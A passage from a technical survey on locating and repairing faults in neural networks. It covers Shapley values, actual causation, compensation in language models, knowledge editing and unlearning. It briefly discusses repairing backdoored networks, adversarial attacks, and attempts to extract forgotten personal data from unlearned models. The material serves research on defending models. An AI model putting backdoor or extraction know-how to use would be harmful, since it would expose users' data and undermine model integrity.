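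A more similar method is counterfactual causality-based repair (CCBR), which Liu, Du, Ding and Qian published in 2024 in *Expert Systems with Applications*. According to Vares and Johnson, CCBR treats the network as a structural causal model, traces counterfactuals to find faulty neurons, and adjusts them with an optimization method called NSGA-III.

In a network, a counterfactual is the output that one particular failing input would have produced if a neuron had taken another value. Pearl's general method is to infer the background conditions from what was observed, change the variable, and recompute the outcome. A network's input contains all the background conditions, so computing a counterfactual only requires running that input with the intervention. Patching is one example, with the new value taken from a passing input. CARE averages such results over many inputs, so a counterfactual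 method has an advantage over CARE only if it uses the separate results for each failing input or chooses the new values better.

NSGA-III differs more clearly from CARE's particle swarm. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate repairs and combines and alters them to produce new ones. It ranks a candidate lower if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, rather than merging misbehaviour and accuracy into a single number. It uses a set of reference points to keep the surviving candidates spread over different trade-offs between the objectives.

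Suppose that there are three candidate repairs:

| Candidate | Remaining misbehaviour | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 4 |
| B | 2% | 1 |
| C | 3% | 2 |

C drops out because B is better in both respects. A and B remain, and the user can choose between them after seeing the results. With CARE, the user has to choose in advance by setting α, the weight on accuracy. CARE's formula would select A for α below 0.4 and B for α above 0.4.

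Vares and Johnson report that CCBR improved fairness and security properties. They also report that it requires heavy computation, reduces accuracy in some cases, and may not work on larger networks.

Two of CCBR's developers have since used another way to score neurons. *Neural Network Repair With Shapley-Guided Search* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a multi-objective search with Shapley values, which average a neuron's effect over different combinations of the other neurons. When y = t · m, the Shapley value of m is the average of its effect when t is good (0) and its effect when t is bad (1), or 0.5. For min(1, t + m) it is also 0.5. The Shapley value is therefore above zero in both cases, whereas inserting alone gives zero in the first and restoring alone gives zero in the second. The number of combinations doubles with every neuron added, so the repairer can only sample them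 in all but very small networks.

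## Neurons that interact: redundancy, joint causes and compensation

When the failure score was min(1, t + m), restoring m's good value did not change the score, because t alone could cause the whole failure. CARE's scores and most of the ablations described earlier share this weakness because they change one neuron at a time, and the effect of changing a neuron can depend on the values of the others.

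### Three networks with the same failure

From here on, the effect of an ablation is the amount by which the failure score falls, so a positive effect is an improvement. Let e1 and e2 be the effects of setting h1 and h2 to zero separately, and e12 the effect of setting both to zero. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects:

interaction = e12 − (e1 + e2)

If y = ½h1 + ½h2 and both activations are 1, ablating either neuron lowers y by ½ and ablating both lowers it by 1, so the interaction is zero. The neurons interact in three other networks. Each has an input with h1 = 1 and y = 1, and an input fails if y is above zero.

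- Redundancy: y = min(1, h1 + h2), with h2 = 1. Either neuron is enough to cause the failure.
- Joint cause: y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), with h2 = 1. The failure needs both neurons.
- Compensation: y = h1 + h3, where h3 = ReLU(a − h1) and a is the activation of another neuron, equal to 1. While h1 is 1, it keeps h3 at 0. If h1 drops to 0, h3 rises to 1 and takes its place.

| | Redundancy | Joint cause | Compensation |
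|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating h1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating the other neuron (h2 or h3) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | +1 |

In the redundant network, single ablations rank h1 and h2 no higher than neurons with no outgoing weights, yet ablating the two together removes the failure. In the joint-cause network, both neurons rank high, but ablating either one removes the failure, so ablating both may damage correct behaviour unnecessarily. The backdoor that made the network classify green cars as frogs had this joint-cause structure, with one neuron for "green" and one for "car".

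The compensating network produces the same numbers as the redundant one, but h3 is inactive during the failure, whereas h2 is active. A suspiciousness score would therefore overlook h3 too.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that methods based on single interventions systematically miss redundant causes, and that redundancy is common in neural networks. He cites as evidence work showing that engineers can remove many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, with little loss in performance. But he concedes that nobody had yet shown a group of components in a large language model in which each alone was enough to produce the whole effect. He writes that causes in a network usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference.

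Whether neurons' effects add up depends partly on the outcome measure. Suppose y = h1 + h2, both activations are 1, and an input fails if y is above 0.5. Ablating one neuron lowers y from 2 to 1, and ablating both lowers it to 0, so the effects on y don't interact. But the input passes only if both are ablated, so the neurons are redundant as measured by the violation rate. This is another reason to use a graded score such as y to choose neurons.

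Vig and colleagues found that the joint effect of neurons in GPT-2 on gender bias far exceeded the sum of their separate effects. This gap is a large positive interaction, though some of it may come from measuring bias as a ratio.

### Testing neurons in groups

Ablating neurons in pairs can reveal these interactions, but testing every pair is practical only in small networks. CARE's census network has 124 hidden neurons and 7,626 pairs. Testing them all on 100 inputs would take about two hours at the speed CARE reached. The traffic-sign classifier has 107,595 neurons and about 5.8 billion pairs. Even at 10,000 runs a second, testing them all on a single image would take nearly a week.

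Testing pairs of neurons may not be enough either. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. At least six voters would have had to switch to change the result. If 11 neurons supported a wrong answer in this way, a repairer would have to ablate six together to see a change in the prediction. The census network has about 4.5 billion groups of six neurons.

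Researchers can test combinations thoroughly in a very small network. In *Systematic Perturbation of an Artificial Neural Network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) removed nodes and links from one such network, which plays an arcade game, first one at a time and then in combination. Single removals gave biased estimates of what each element contributed and missed contributions that appeared when several elements were removed at once.

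For larger networks, Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. The repairer ablates the neuron with the largest effect, leaves it ablated, and tests the remaining neurons again. Each round takes about as many runs as testing single neurons. In the redundant network, ablating h2 has an effect of 1 once h1 is ablated. But in the first round h1 and h2 both have an effect of zero, so the repairer has no reason to start with either.

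### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a reward among players who earned it together. A neuron's Shapley value is the average effect of ablating it, taken over all possible orders of ablating the neurons. Each neuron has a value of ½ in the redundant and joint-cause networks, as m did for min(1, t + m) and t · m. In the compensating network, h1 and h3 also have values of ½.

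The reason is easy to see from the definition of interaction. With two neurons there are only two orders. Ablating h1 first has an effect of e1, and ablating it after h2 has an effect of e12 − e2, which equals e1 plus the interaction. Averaging the two gives

Shapley value of h1 = e1 + ½ · interaction

Each neuron's Shapley value includes half of the interaction, so it is 0 + ½ = ½ for redundancy and 1 − ½ = ½ for a joint cause. A repairer therefore can't tell from the Shapley values alone whether to change one neuron or two, but can by comparing them with the single effects. With two neurons, if one neuron's Shapley value is above its single effect, the other neuron can substitute for it, and if the value is below, the failure needs both.

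Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the idea to image classifiers. For a network with n neurons, the value of neuron i is

φi = (1/n) Σ [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every group S of the other neurons. V(S) is the network's performance when only the neurons in S work, |S| is their number, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. The values add up to the total, and interchangeable neurons get equal values. These two properties are enough to give the answer ½ in all three small networks.

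The components in these experiments were filters, which respond to the same pattern anywhere in an image. Ghorbani and Zou ablated a filter by fixing its output at its mean. To avoid testing every group, they ablated filters one at a time in random orders, and stopped each run once the network's performance fell below a threshold. They also stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100. Each way of stopping early saved almost 90% of the computation.

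In the image classifier Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, ablating the 10 with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%. Ablating the top 20 cut it to 8%, while ablating 20 random filters made no difference.

Ghorbani and Zou then used the values for two repairs. In the first, the network classified faces by gender and did badly on Black women. They scored its 2,976 filters by their contribution to accuracy on a set of photographs balanced by race and gender, and ablated those with the most negative values. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy on the balanced set rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the original dataset fell slightly.

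The other repair dealt with images that an attacker had altered imperceptibly so that Inception-v3 would put them in a randomly chosen class. Ablating 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 74% to 67%. The repaired network remained vulnerable to an attacker who knew which filters were gone. The success rate of attacks built on other networks fell by 37% on average.

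Both repairs did better than ones guided by conductance, a gradient-based score related to integrated gradients. For the face classifier, conductance reached only 88.7% after ablating 105 filters. For the attacks, it needed 20 filters and left accuracy at 53.2%. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that allowing for interactions made the difference. Testing that would require comparing the repairs with ones guided by single ablations. Ghorbani and Zou report a comparison with single ablations only for a different task, finding the filters that matter for one class, where Shapley values did better. They also used the same set of photographs to choose the filters for the face repair and to measure the improvement, which weakens that result.

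Shapley values are also worse at detecting redundant filters in a large network than the two-neuron example suggests. The savings from stopping early imply that a network may stop working once about a tenth of its filters are gone. If two filters are perfect backups for each other, ablating one has an effect only when the other is already gone and the network still works, which happens in about 1 in 200 random orders. A filter that causes the same effect alone does so in about 1 in 10 orders, so it gets about 20 times the value of either backup, compared with twice the value in the two-neuron example.

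Exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, so repair methods have to approximate them, as SHARPEN does (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*).

### Actual causes and responsibility

A different remedy starts from one particular failure and looks for what caused it. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined such an actual cause in terms of a structural causal model. In the version that Chockler and Halpern use, an activation h = x is an actual cause of a failure if it meets three conditions:

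1. The neuron really had the value x, and the input really failed.
2. There is some setting of other neurons, called a contingency, under which the failure depends on h. The input passes if h changes and fails if h keeps the value x. It must also go on failing if any of the neurons outside the contingency are put back to their original values.
3. No smaller set of activations would do. (This matters when the candidate cause is a group of neurons.)

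They then define the degree of responsibility as

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other neurons whose values the contingency has to change. If h is not a cause, its responsibility is zero.

In the redundant network, changing h1 alone leaves y at 1. The failure depends on h1 only once h2 has been set to zero, so k = 1 and each neuron has a responsibility of ½. In the joint-cause network, neither neuron requires the other to be changed first, so each has a responsibility of 1. Responsibility distinguishes the two cases, which Shapley values do not. The number of neurons to ablate is 1 divided by the responsibility.

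Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, illustrates the same two cases with a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If either alone would have started the fire, each has a responsibility of ½. If the wood was so wet that it took both, each has a responsibility of 1. In the election won by 11 votes to 0, each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

Chockler and Halpern propose using responsibility to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If no component has a responsibility above 1/3 for a desirable result, the system can lose any two components and still produce it. When the result is a failure, the same robustness makes the failure harder to repair.

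Compensation is harder to classify. It has the same structure as a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so if she hadn't thrown. The definition allows a contingency in which Billy throws but his rock is held to not hitting the bottle, as actually happened. This contingency changes no actual values, and under it the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, so her responsibility is 1 and Billy's is 0. Similarly, holding h3 at 0 gives h1 a responsibility of 1 and h3 a responsibility of 0.

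Chockler and Halpern point out that this contingency may be unreasonable, since Billy's aim is perfect. If we rule it out, we need a contingency in which Billy doesn't throw, and Suzy's responsibility drops to ½. Setting a to 0 is the equivalent in the network, and it gives h1 a responsibility of ½.

The better version for repair depends on which weights the repair will change. Setting only the weight from h1 to y to zero leaves h1 at 1, so h1 still holds h3 at 0 and the failure disappears. This matches the responsibility of 1. Deleting h1 lets h3 cause the failure instead, so the repair must also address h3, which matches the responsibility of ½. But h3 has a responsibility of zero in both versions because it played no part in the actual failure. Shapley values are more useful for finding it.

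Responsibility also has general weaknesses, some of which Halpern acknowledges when he calls the definition naive. It counts how many variables have to change but ignores how much each contributes. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both back the winner. If each must cast all their votes together, the smaller voter is not a cause of the victory. If they can split their votes, the smaller voter has a responsibility of ½, and would even with 1 vote to the other's 1,000. Activations can take any value, so a neuron that contributes almost nothing could also score ½. Restricting contingencies to the replacement value used in the ablations, such as zero, would prevent this.

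Responsibility is also hard to compute. Deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-complete even when every variable has only two possible values, and harder when variables can have more values. Computing responsibility is therefore practical for a shortlist of neurons but not for a whole network.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) gives a later, stricter version of the definition, in which contingencies may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. Under this version, neither h1 nor h2 in the redundant network is a cause on its own. The cause is the pair, and the repairer has to ablate both.

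### Ablating on failing inputs, inserting on passing ones

Mueller recommends a test that takes less work. The researcher ablates a neuron where it is active, also forces it to a high value where it is inactive, and keeps it as a candidate if either intervention has an effect. The two interventions correspond to the restoring and inserting experiments described under mediation.

For each small network, take a passing input on which all the activations, including a, are zero. As before, inserting one neuron produces the failure when either is enough and does nothing when the failure needs both. In the compensating network, inserting either h1 or h3 produces the failure. These are the results of all the tests, with the value for h1 first in each cell:

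| Test | Redundancy | Joint cause | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate one neuron | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Insert one neuron | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Responsibility, holding other neurons allowed | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Neurons to ablate | both | either | both |

Each neuron responds to either ablation or insertion, and testing both takes twice the work of single ablations. If a neuron responds to insertion but not to ablation, that is a sign that something else can also produce the failure.

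Inserting activations also produces more false leads. Suppose we add a neuron h4 to the redundant network, so that y = min(1, h1 + h2 + h4), and h4 is zero on every input the network receives. Inserting h4 = 1 causes a failure, but no repair needs to change h4. A repairer can't dismiss h4 just because it is inactive on the failing inputs, since h3 in the compensating network is inactive on them too. Ablating h1 distinguishes the two, because h3 then becomes active and h4 doesn't.

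Varied inputs also help distinguish neurons that have similar effects. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, both of which make a language model more likely to name a country. They would look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but testing the model on questions that involve only geography or only politics would reveal the difference.

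### Compensation in language models

Researchers measure compensation by ablating a component twice, once with the later layers frozen at their original activations and once with those layers responding as usual. The frozen run gives the component's direct effect. In the small network, the direct effect is 1 and the effect when the later layers respond is 0. Compensation accounts for the difference.

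McGrath and colleagues named this behaviour the Hydra effect. They found it in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This was surprising because they had trained the model without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. They also found that ablating one layer usually affected only a few later ones. If this also holds for failures, a repairer won't have to search the whole network for the component that takes over.

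Their second finding shows that compensation doesn't require a backup. Some late feed-forward layers lower the score of whichever word the model currently favours. The following network does something similar:

- k = ½(h1 + h2)
- y = h1 + h2 − k

With h1 = h2 = 1, both k and y are 1. Ablating h1 with k frozen lowers y to 0. If k is free to change, it falls to ½, and y falls only to ½. The effect is half as large because k subtracts less, even though no new neuron has become active.

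In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in several families of models and found that later components partly restored the lost effect. The amount restored varied a good deal from prompt to prompt. They identified two mechanisms for this compensation. In the first, which resembles neuron k, a small set of neurons that normally erase part of a head's output erase less of it when the head is gone. In the second, the model's final normalization step, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size, can enlarge what remains when a head's contribution is missing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) continues this research.

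Partial compensation is less of a problem for localization than the complete compensation in the small example. Mueller writes that simple ablations would find the component that normally causes the effect but miss its backup. In the compensating network they miss both, because h3 replaces h1 completely. If h3 replaced only 70% of h1's contribution, ablating h1 would have an effect of 0.3, and a repairer could find h1, then ablate it and look for the backup. However, if the measured effect is noisy, h1 can easily rank below a neuron that contributes less but has no backup.

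Compensation also makes it risky to trace a failure backwards one link at a time. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but the boulder didn't save him, because he would have lived without it. In the compensating network, h1 controls h3, and h3 can raise y, yet ablating h1 leaves y unchanged. Mueller thinks such intermediate links are worth keeping in an explanation of how a network works, but suggests it may be enough to keep the components that affect the output when editing one.

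In the small network, cutting one outgoing weight avoided the problem. This is seldom possible in a transformer, because each head adds its output to a hidden state that all later layers take as input. Changing a head's output weights alters both its direct contribution to the final scores and the input to the layers that compensate for it. A change to one head is therefore likely to achieve less than the head's direct effect suggests.

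### A repair found together with its cause

*Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) applies actual causation to a learned controller's input-output behavior rather than to its neurons. It treats the controller as a table that lists an output for each range of inputs, and searches for the entries that caused the system to fail. The search changes many entries at once, so it can find causes that act only in combination.

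Their test case is the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill within 110 time steps. It can do this only by first backing up the opposite slope to gain momentum. A small neural network controlled the car and missed the deadline. Lu and colleagues divided the car's position into 18 intervals and its velocity into 14, making 252 input cells, and divided the control signal into 20 levels. Their method then had two steps:

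1. Fill in the whole table at random and simulate the car. Repeat until a table gets the car to the top in time.
2. Move the entries of this successful table back towards the original controller's outputs, one level at a time. Keep each move if the car still succeeds and undo it if the car fails.

The entries that still differ from the original are the cause, and their new values are the repair. In the example Lu and colleagues describe in detail, 153 of the 252 entries differed. The second step took 1,231 simulations and about two and a half hours, or 83 minutes with a faster search. They obtained three repairs from three random tables, and the car reached its target with each one.

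The result is not yet a usable repair of a neural network. It covers only one starting position, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the car may fail from others. The method also produces a table, which must replace the network or serve as a target for retraining it. The "cause" includes most of the controller, since 61% of the cells were changed.

The set may also be larger than necessary. Lu and colleagues offer a proof that no smaller part of the change would work, but their second step tests only one move at a time. For example, three cells might be changed in a case where the car succeeds only if the third is changed and the first two are either both changed or both original. Undoing any one change makes the car fail, so the search keeps all three, even though undoing the first two together would have worked.

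If the first step tries 3,838 tables and all of them fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 random tables would succeed. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the cause lies elsewhere. But there are 20²⁵² possible tables, so even if only a tiny fraction would succeed, the search could have missed an enormous number of repairs.

A repairer could adapt the second step to neurons by ablating a whole shortlist at once, checking that the failure disappears, and then restoring the neurons one by one, ablating a neuron again only if the failure returns. In the redundant and compensating networks, restoring either neuron brings the failure back, so both stay ablated. In the joint-cause network, the failure returns only when the second neuron is also restored, so only the second stays ablated. All three results are correct, and the search needs about one run per neuron for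 each input, instead of one per pair of neurons.

However, ablating a long list of neurons can damage the network so much that the failure disappears only because of the damage, so the passing inputs have to keep passing throughout. The order of restoration also matters. In the joint-cause network, the repairer keeps whichever neuron is restored first, so it makes sense to start with the neurons that passing inputs depend on most.

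## Causes of a failure and good places to repair it

Programmers usually fix a bug by finding the faulty line and changing it. For a neural network, the same habit leads to an argument with two steps:

1. The neurons with the largest effect on a failure are where the fault lies.
2. The place where the fault lies is the best place to edit.

Sun and colleagues reason similarly when they write that repair requires finding the neurons that cause the defect. A chain of two neurons is a counterexample to the first step of this reasoning, and experiments on language models cast doubt on the second.

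### Faults and conduits

Suppose a network should output its own input, so that y = x for every positive x, but it computes this instead:

- h1 = 2x
- h2 = h1
- y = h2

At x = 1 the output is 2. Forcing either h1 or h2 to 1 brings the output to 1 and fixes the failure. The two neurons have the same effect whatever value we choose, because h2 passes on anything we put into h1. We can repair the network equally well by halving the weight into h1, the weight from h1 to h2, or the weight from h2 to the output.

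Which neuron is at fault depends on what each one should compute. If h1 should equal x, then h1 is at fault because it produces a wrong value from a correct input, and h2 correctly copies that value. If h1 should equal 2x, the error comes later, possibly because h2 should have halved the value and didn't. The measured effects are the same in both cases. A program's specification often says what an intermediate variable should contain, but the requirements on a network usually cover only its output.

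Now add a second output, z = h1:

| Repair | y | z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2x | 2x |
| Halve the weight into h1 | x | x |
| Halve the weight from h1 to h2 | x | 2x |

If users need z to be 2x, h2 is the better repair site, because changing h1 would break a correct output. If z should also be x, the repairer should change h1. Interventions help with this choice, since forcing h1 to a new value changes both outputs and forcing h2 changes only y. But they don't reveal which neuron was at fault, because even when z has to be 2x, we could attribute the failure either to h2 not halving its input or to the output y not halving h2.

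A copy of the network from before it failed would supply the missing standard. Fan, He and colleagues created such a case in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026). In a copy of a language model with 27 billion parameters, they overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with noise 200 times as large as the normal spread of its weights. The original model solved 58.5% of 200 mathematics problems, and the damaged copy solved none. The undamaged model then tried to repair the copy. It could inspect and edit the copy's weights and test the results, but it couldn't train the copy or read the original weights.

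The damage showed up far from its source. Activations in the copy grew from about 0.5 in the first layer to about 225 in the last, and the model's first edits, which assumed that the fault was in the earliest layers, did not help. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 in the others. It capped weights at 15 times the median in the damaged matrix, and also in 19 matrices from layers 0 to 10. Fan and colleagues tested the parts of this repair separately:

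| Matrices changed | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| The 19 other matrices | still broken |
| All 20 matrices | 33.0% |
| The damaged matrix alone | 55.0% |

The fault in this case had a single location, which was by far the best place to edit. The 19 unnecessary changes made the result 22 percentage points worse. The repair didn't need to recover the original weights, since the capped values in the damaged rows were uncorrelated with them. But this was one very crude kind of damage, which a simple comparison of weights could expose. A failure that a network learned in training may have no single location.

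Someone with access to the original model could copy its complete hidden states into the damaged copy, for every word of the text. Doing this after layer 30 or any later layer would fix the failure, because all the later layers are intact. Copying the states from before layer 30 would not help, so the *earliest* layer at which copying works is the damaged one. Ranking layers by their effect would not have found it, because 34 layers would tie.

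### Editing a fact in a layer that does not store it

The belief that a fault's location is the best place to edit has been tested most thoroughly in language models. Meng and colleagues, who developed causal tracing, also developed ROME, which changes the facts a GPT model recalls by altering one weight matrix in the feed-forward module of a single layer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, ROME is usually applied to layer 6, because tracing effects averaged over many facts are largest in early layers. But tracing locates many individual facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

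Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and replaced each with a false one. For example, they edited the model to say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They measured success as a fraction of the largest possible improvement, where p is the probability of the new, false answer:

rewrite score = (p after the edit − p before) / (1 − p before)

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and ROME's success in rewriting it was −0.13, so facts with a larger effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. If editing works best where the model stores a fact, the correlation should be positive.

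They also made the edits at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and calculated how much of the variation in the rewrite score they could predict, expressed as R² (0 is none, 1 is all).

| Information used for the prediction | R² |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Knowing where a fact is stored therefore adds almost nothing to knowing which layer was edited when predicting the rewrite score. These figures may exaggerate how little it adds. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer, and scores this close to the maximum vary too little for tracing to predict much.

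Other tests suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with paraphrased questions, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, and a localization method that sets activations to zero. Across combinations of four weight-editing methods and five tasks, the layer alone gave an average R² of 0.585. That left much of the variance unexplained, yet adding the tracing effect never raised R² by more than about 0.03.

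The five tasks were meant to bring editing closer to tracing. Besides injecting a false fact, the researchers erased the true one, strengthened it, or made the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject. In the last task, Fact Forcing, they added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the correct answer anyway. This task has little practical use, but it has the same input and goal as causal tracing. Tracing helped most here, explaining an extra 3% of the variation when they edited by fine-tuning, compared with at most 1.5% in the other tasks. Even so, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

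Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so, which would let an edit in one layer override what the others contribute. They find this puzzling because swapping whole layers of a transformer badly damages it.

These experiments compared layers, so they don't show that the choice of neurons within a layer is unimportant. When CARE repaired backdoors, selecting different neurons while keeping the same search made a large difference. The layer experiments also replaced correct answers with wrong ones rather than repairing failures. Their results do undermine the inference that the place where a model stores something is the place to edit it.

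### Why an edit can work almost anywhere

Makelov, Lange and Nanda give a mechanism for this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). It is easiest to see with two neurons in one layer, in a model that reads about either the Eiffel Tower or the Colosseum:

- u is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, but has an outgoing weight of zero.
- v is 0 for both landmarks and has an outgoing weight of 1.

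The layer outputs v, which is 0 for both landmarks. Copying u, v or both from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run leaves the output at 0, so we would correctly conclude that this layer passes no information to the rest of the model that distinguishes the landmarks.

But suppose we copy only the sum u + v and leave the difference u − v at 0. The sum becomes 1, so u and v are both ½ and the output rises to ½. The intervention has used the variation in u, which normally doesn't affect the output, to switch on v, which is normally inactive.

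Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in a language model on the name-completion task. Patching a single direction (a weighted combination of neurons) in the feed-forward module of layer 8 reduced the difference between the two names' logits by 46.7%. Removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the module's output shrank the reduction to 13.5%. Patching the whole module slightly increased the difference, by 8%. They also found such directions after replacing the module's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch is weak evidence of what the module had learned.

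ROME can exploit the same kind of pathway. It changes a weight matrix W to

W + a·bᵀ

The vector b responds to the subject's activation pattern, and the module then adds a to the hidden state. In the two-neuron example, giving u an outgoing weight would have this effect. The edit needs a layer whose activations distinguish the subject and whose output can influence the answer, but that layer doesn't have to supply the fact already. The earlier repair of the 100-input network, which gave h2 an outgoing weight, worked the same way.

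Makelov and colleagues tested the connection by approximating ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL with interventions on a single direction. The edits and interventions were very similar in layers 20 to 35. When the team removed the part of each direction that normally has no influence, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

An edit can work through a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't normally use. This is acceptable because an edit is supposed to change how the model works, but it means that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer held the fact. Similarly, fixing a failure by changing some neurons doesn't confirm that those neurons caused it.

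### When the location is known in advance

Causal tracing might simply be wrong about where facts are stored. Lee, Hwang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025) by choosing the location themselves. Unlearning means making a model forget particular data while keeping the rest of its knowledge. The experiment used 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious writers and had three steps:

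1. Train a language model on 90% of the questions.
2. Select 10% of its feed-forward neurons at random, and train only their outgoing weights on the remaining questions.
3. Make the model forget those remaining questions by changing either the same weights or the outgoing weights of a different random 10% of neurons.

Making a model forget something usually damages its other knowledge too, so Lee and colleagues compared the trade-off between forgetting and retention. They used two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, four unlearning methods and two ways of scoring the trade-off. Results for the right and wrong neurons did not differ significantly in any of the 16 comparisons, and every p-value was above 0.3. For the method NPO on the larger model, the area under the curve of forgetting against retention was 0.619 with the right neurons and 0.625 with the wrong ones. With five runs per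 comparison, the test could have missed a small advantage but probably not a large one.

One possible explanation is that these methods adjust weights according to the model's answers, which many combinations of weights can produce. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct target, changing the weights so that each layer's feed-forward output matched its output before step 2. But adjusting the wrong neurons could reproduce these outputs about as well as adjusting the right ones.

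A separate test used three existing localization methods to select the neurons to change. Selecting neurons at random gave a better trade-off than any of the three methods on both models.

This is limited evidence about ordinary models, because their training may update every weight and spread information more widely. The researchers also measured the scores immediately after unlearning and did not try to recover the forgotten data.

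### Overriding a behaviour or removing its source

The chain with two outputs shows why recovery matters. Suppose both y and z should equal x, but the repairer checks only y. Halving the weight from h1 to h2 corrects y and so passes every test, but h1 still produces 2x and z is still wrong. This repair *overrides* the bad value only on the path to y. Halving the weight into h1 instead removes the bad value and corrects both outputs. In a language model, y might be the answer to a direct question and z the answer to the same question in multiple-choice form.

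Guo, Syed and colleagues tested this difference in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) by changing the sport that three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, associate with each of 16 or 64 athletes. Earlier research had suggested that some feed-forward layers look up an athlete's sport and that later components extract it and turn it into an answer. The study compared editing the lookup layers with editing components chosen by their effect on the output, for instance through causal tracing, and allowed the same number of weights to change in each case.

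Edits to the lookup layers carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where the models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after edits to components chosen in other ways. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the information that the edits were meant to remove when causal tracing had guided the edits, compared with about 20% when the edits were to the lookup layers.

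After the edits guided by tracing, simple classifiers trained to read an athlete's sport from the activations could still identify the original sport almost perfectly in early layers. The old fact was still there, and the edits had mainly changed what happened to it in later layers.

This is evidence against the belief that the largest effects show where the fault is. Choosing components by their effect on the output favoured those that extract a fact, which are conduits in the chain, over those that supply it. But the experiment supports editing at the source once someone has found it. So the claim that localization doesn't matter for editing is too strong, at least if the edit has to survive rephrasing and further training.

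Interventions can still help find good places to repair. For the sports facts, Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers by observation, choosing those where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly. They could not use such classifiers for a broader set of facts, so they intervened on the paths between components instead. They first found the components that act directly on the answer, and then those that feed them. Measuring only the effect on the final answer would not have separated these two groups.

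The advantage was not universal, since the different selections did about equally well when the model was edited to say that every athlete in one sport plays golf. The relearning result comes from the sports task alone, because retraining could not recover the answers for the broader set of facts, whichever components had been edited.

In *LACUNA* (2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues knew where the information was stored and also attempted recovery. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's data could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. They then tried to remove the details of people in three groups from the models while keeping those of people in the other three.

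Their measure of precision is the probability that a random weight holding the data to be forgotten scores higher than a random weight not holding it, on a measure of how the unlearning method changed each weight. Chance is 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, so the location of its changes was almost unrelated to the location of the data. OracleGrad, a simple method confined to the correct weights, scored 0.915.

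On ordinary questions, SimNPO hid the email addresses nearly as well as OracleGrad. The gap grew when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models further on other people's details and then made 200 attempts to extract each forgotten address. OracleGrad leaked the fewest addresses, followed by SimNPO, while two methods that select components before editing leaked many more.

The result depended on the kind of data. SimNPO resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad did for numerical details such as phone numbers, and one of the leakier methods revealed no phone numbers in the larger model. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of location. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in how it removes data as well as in which weights it changes, and none of the other methods applies OracleGrad's procedure to the wrong weights. Lee and colleagues had that control but did not try to recover the data.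 Adding a recovery attempt to their experiment would show how much of OracleGrad's robustness comes from knowing the location.

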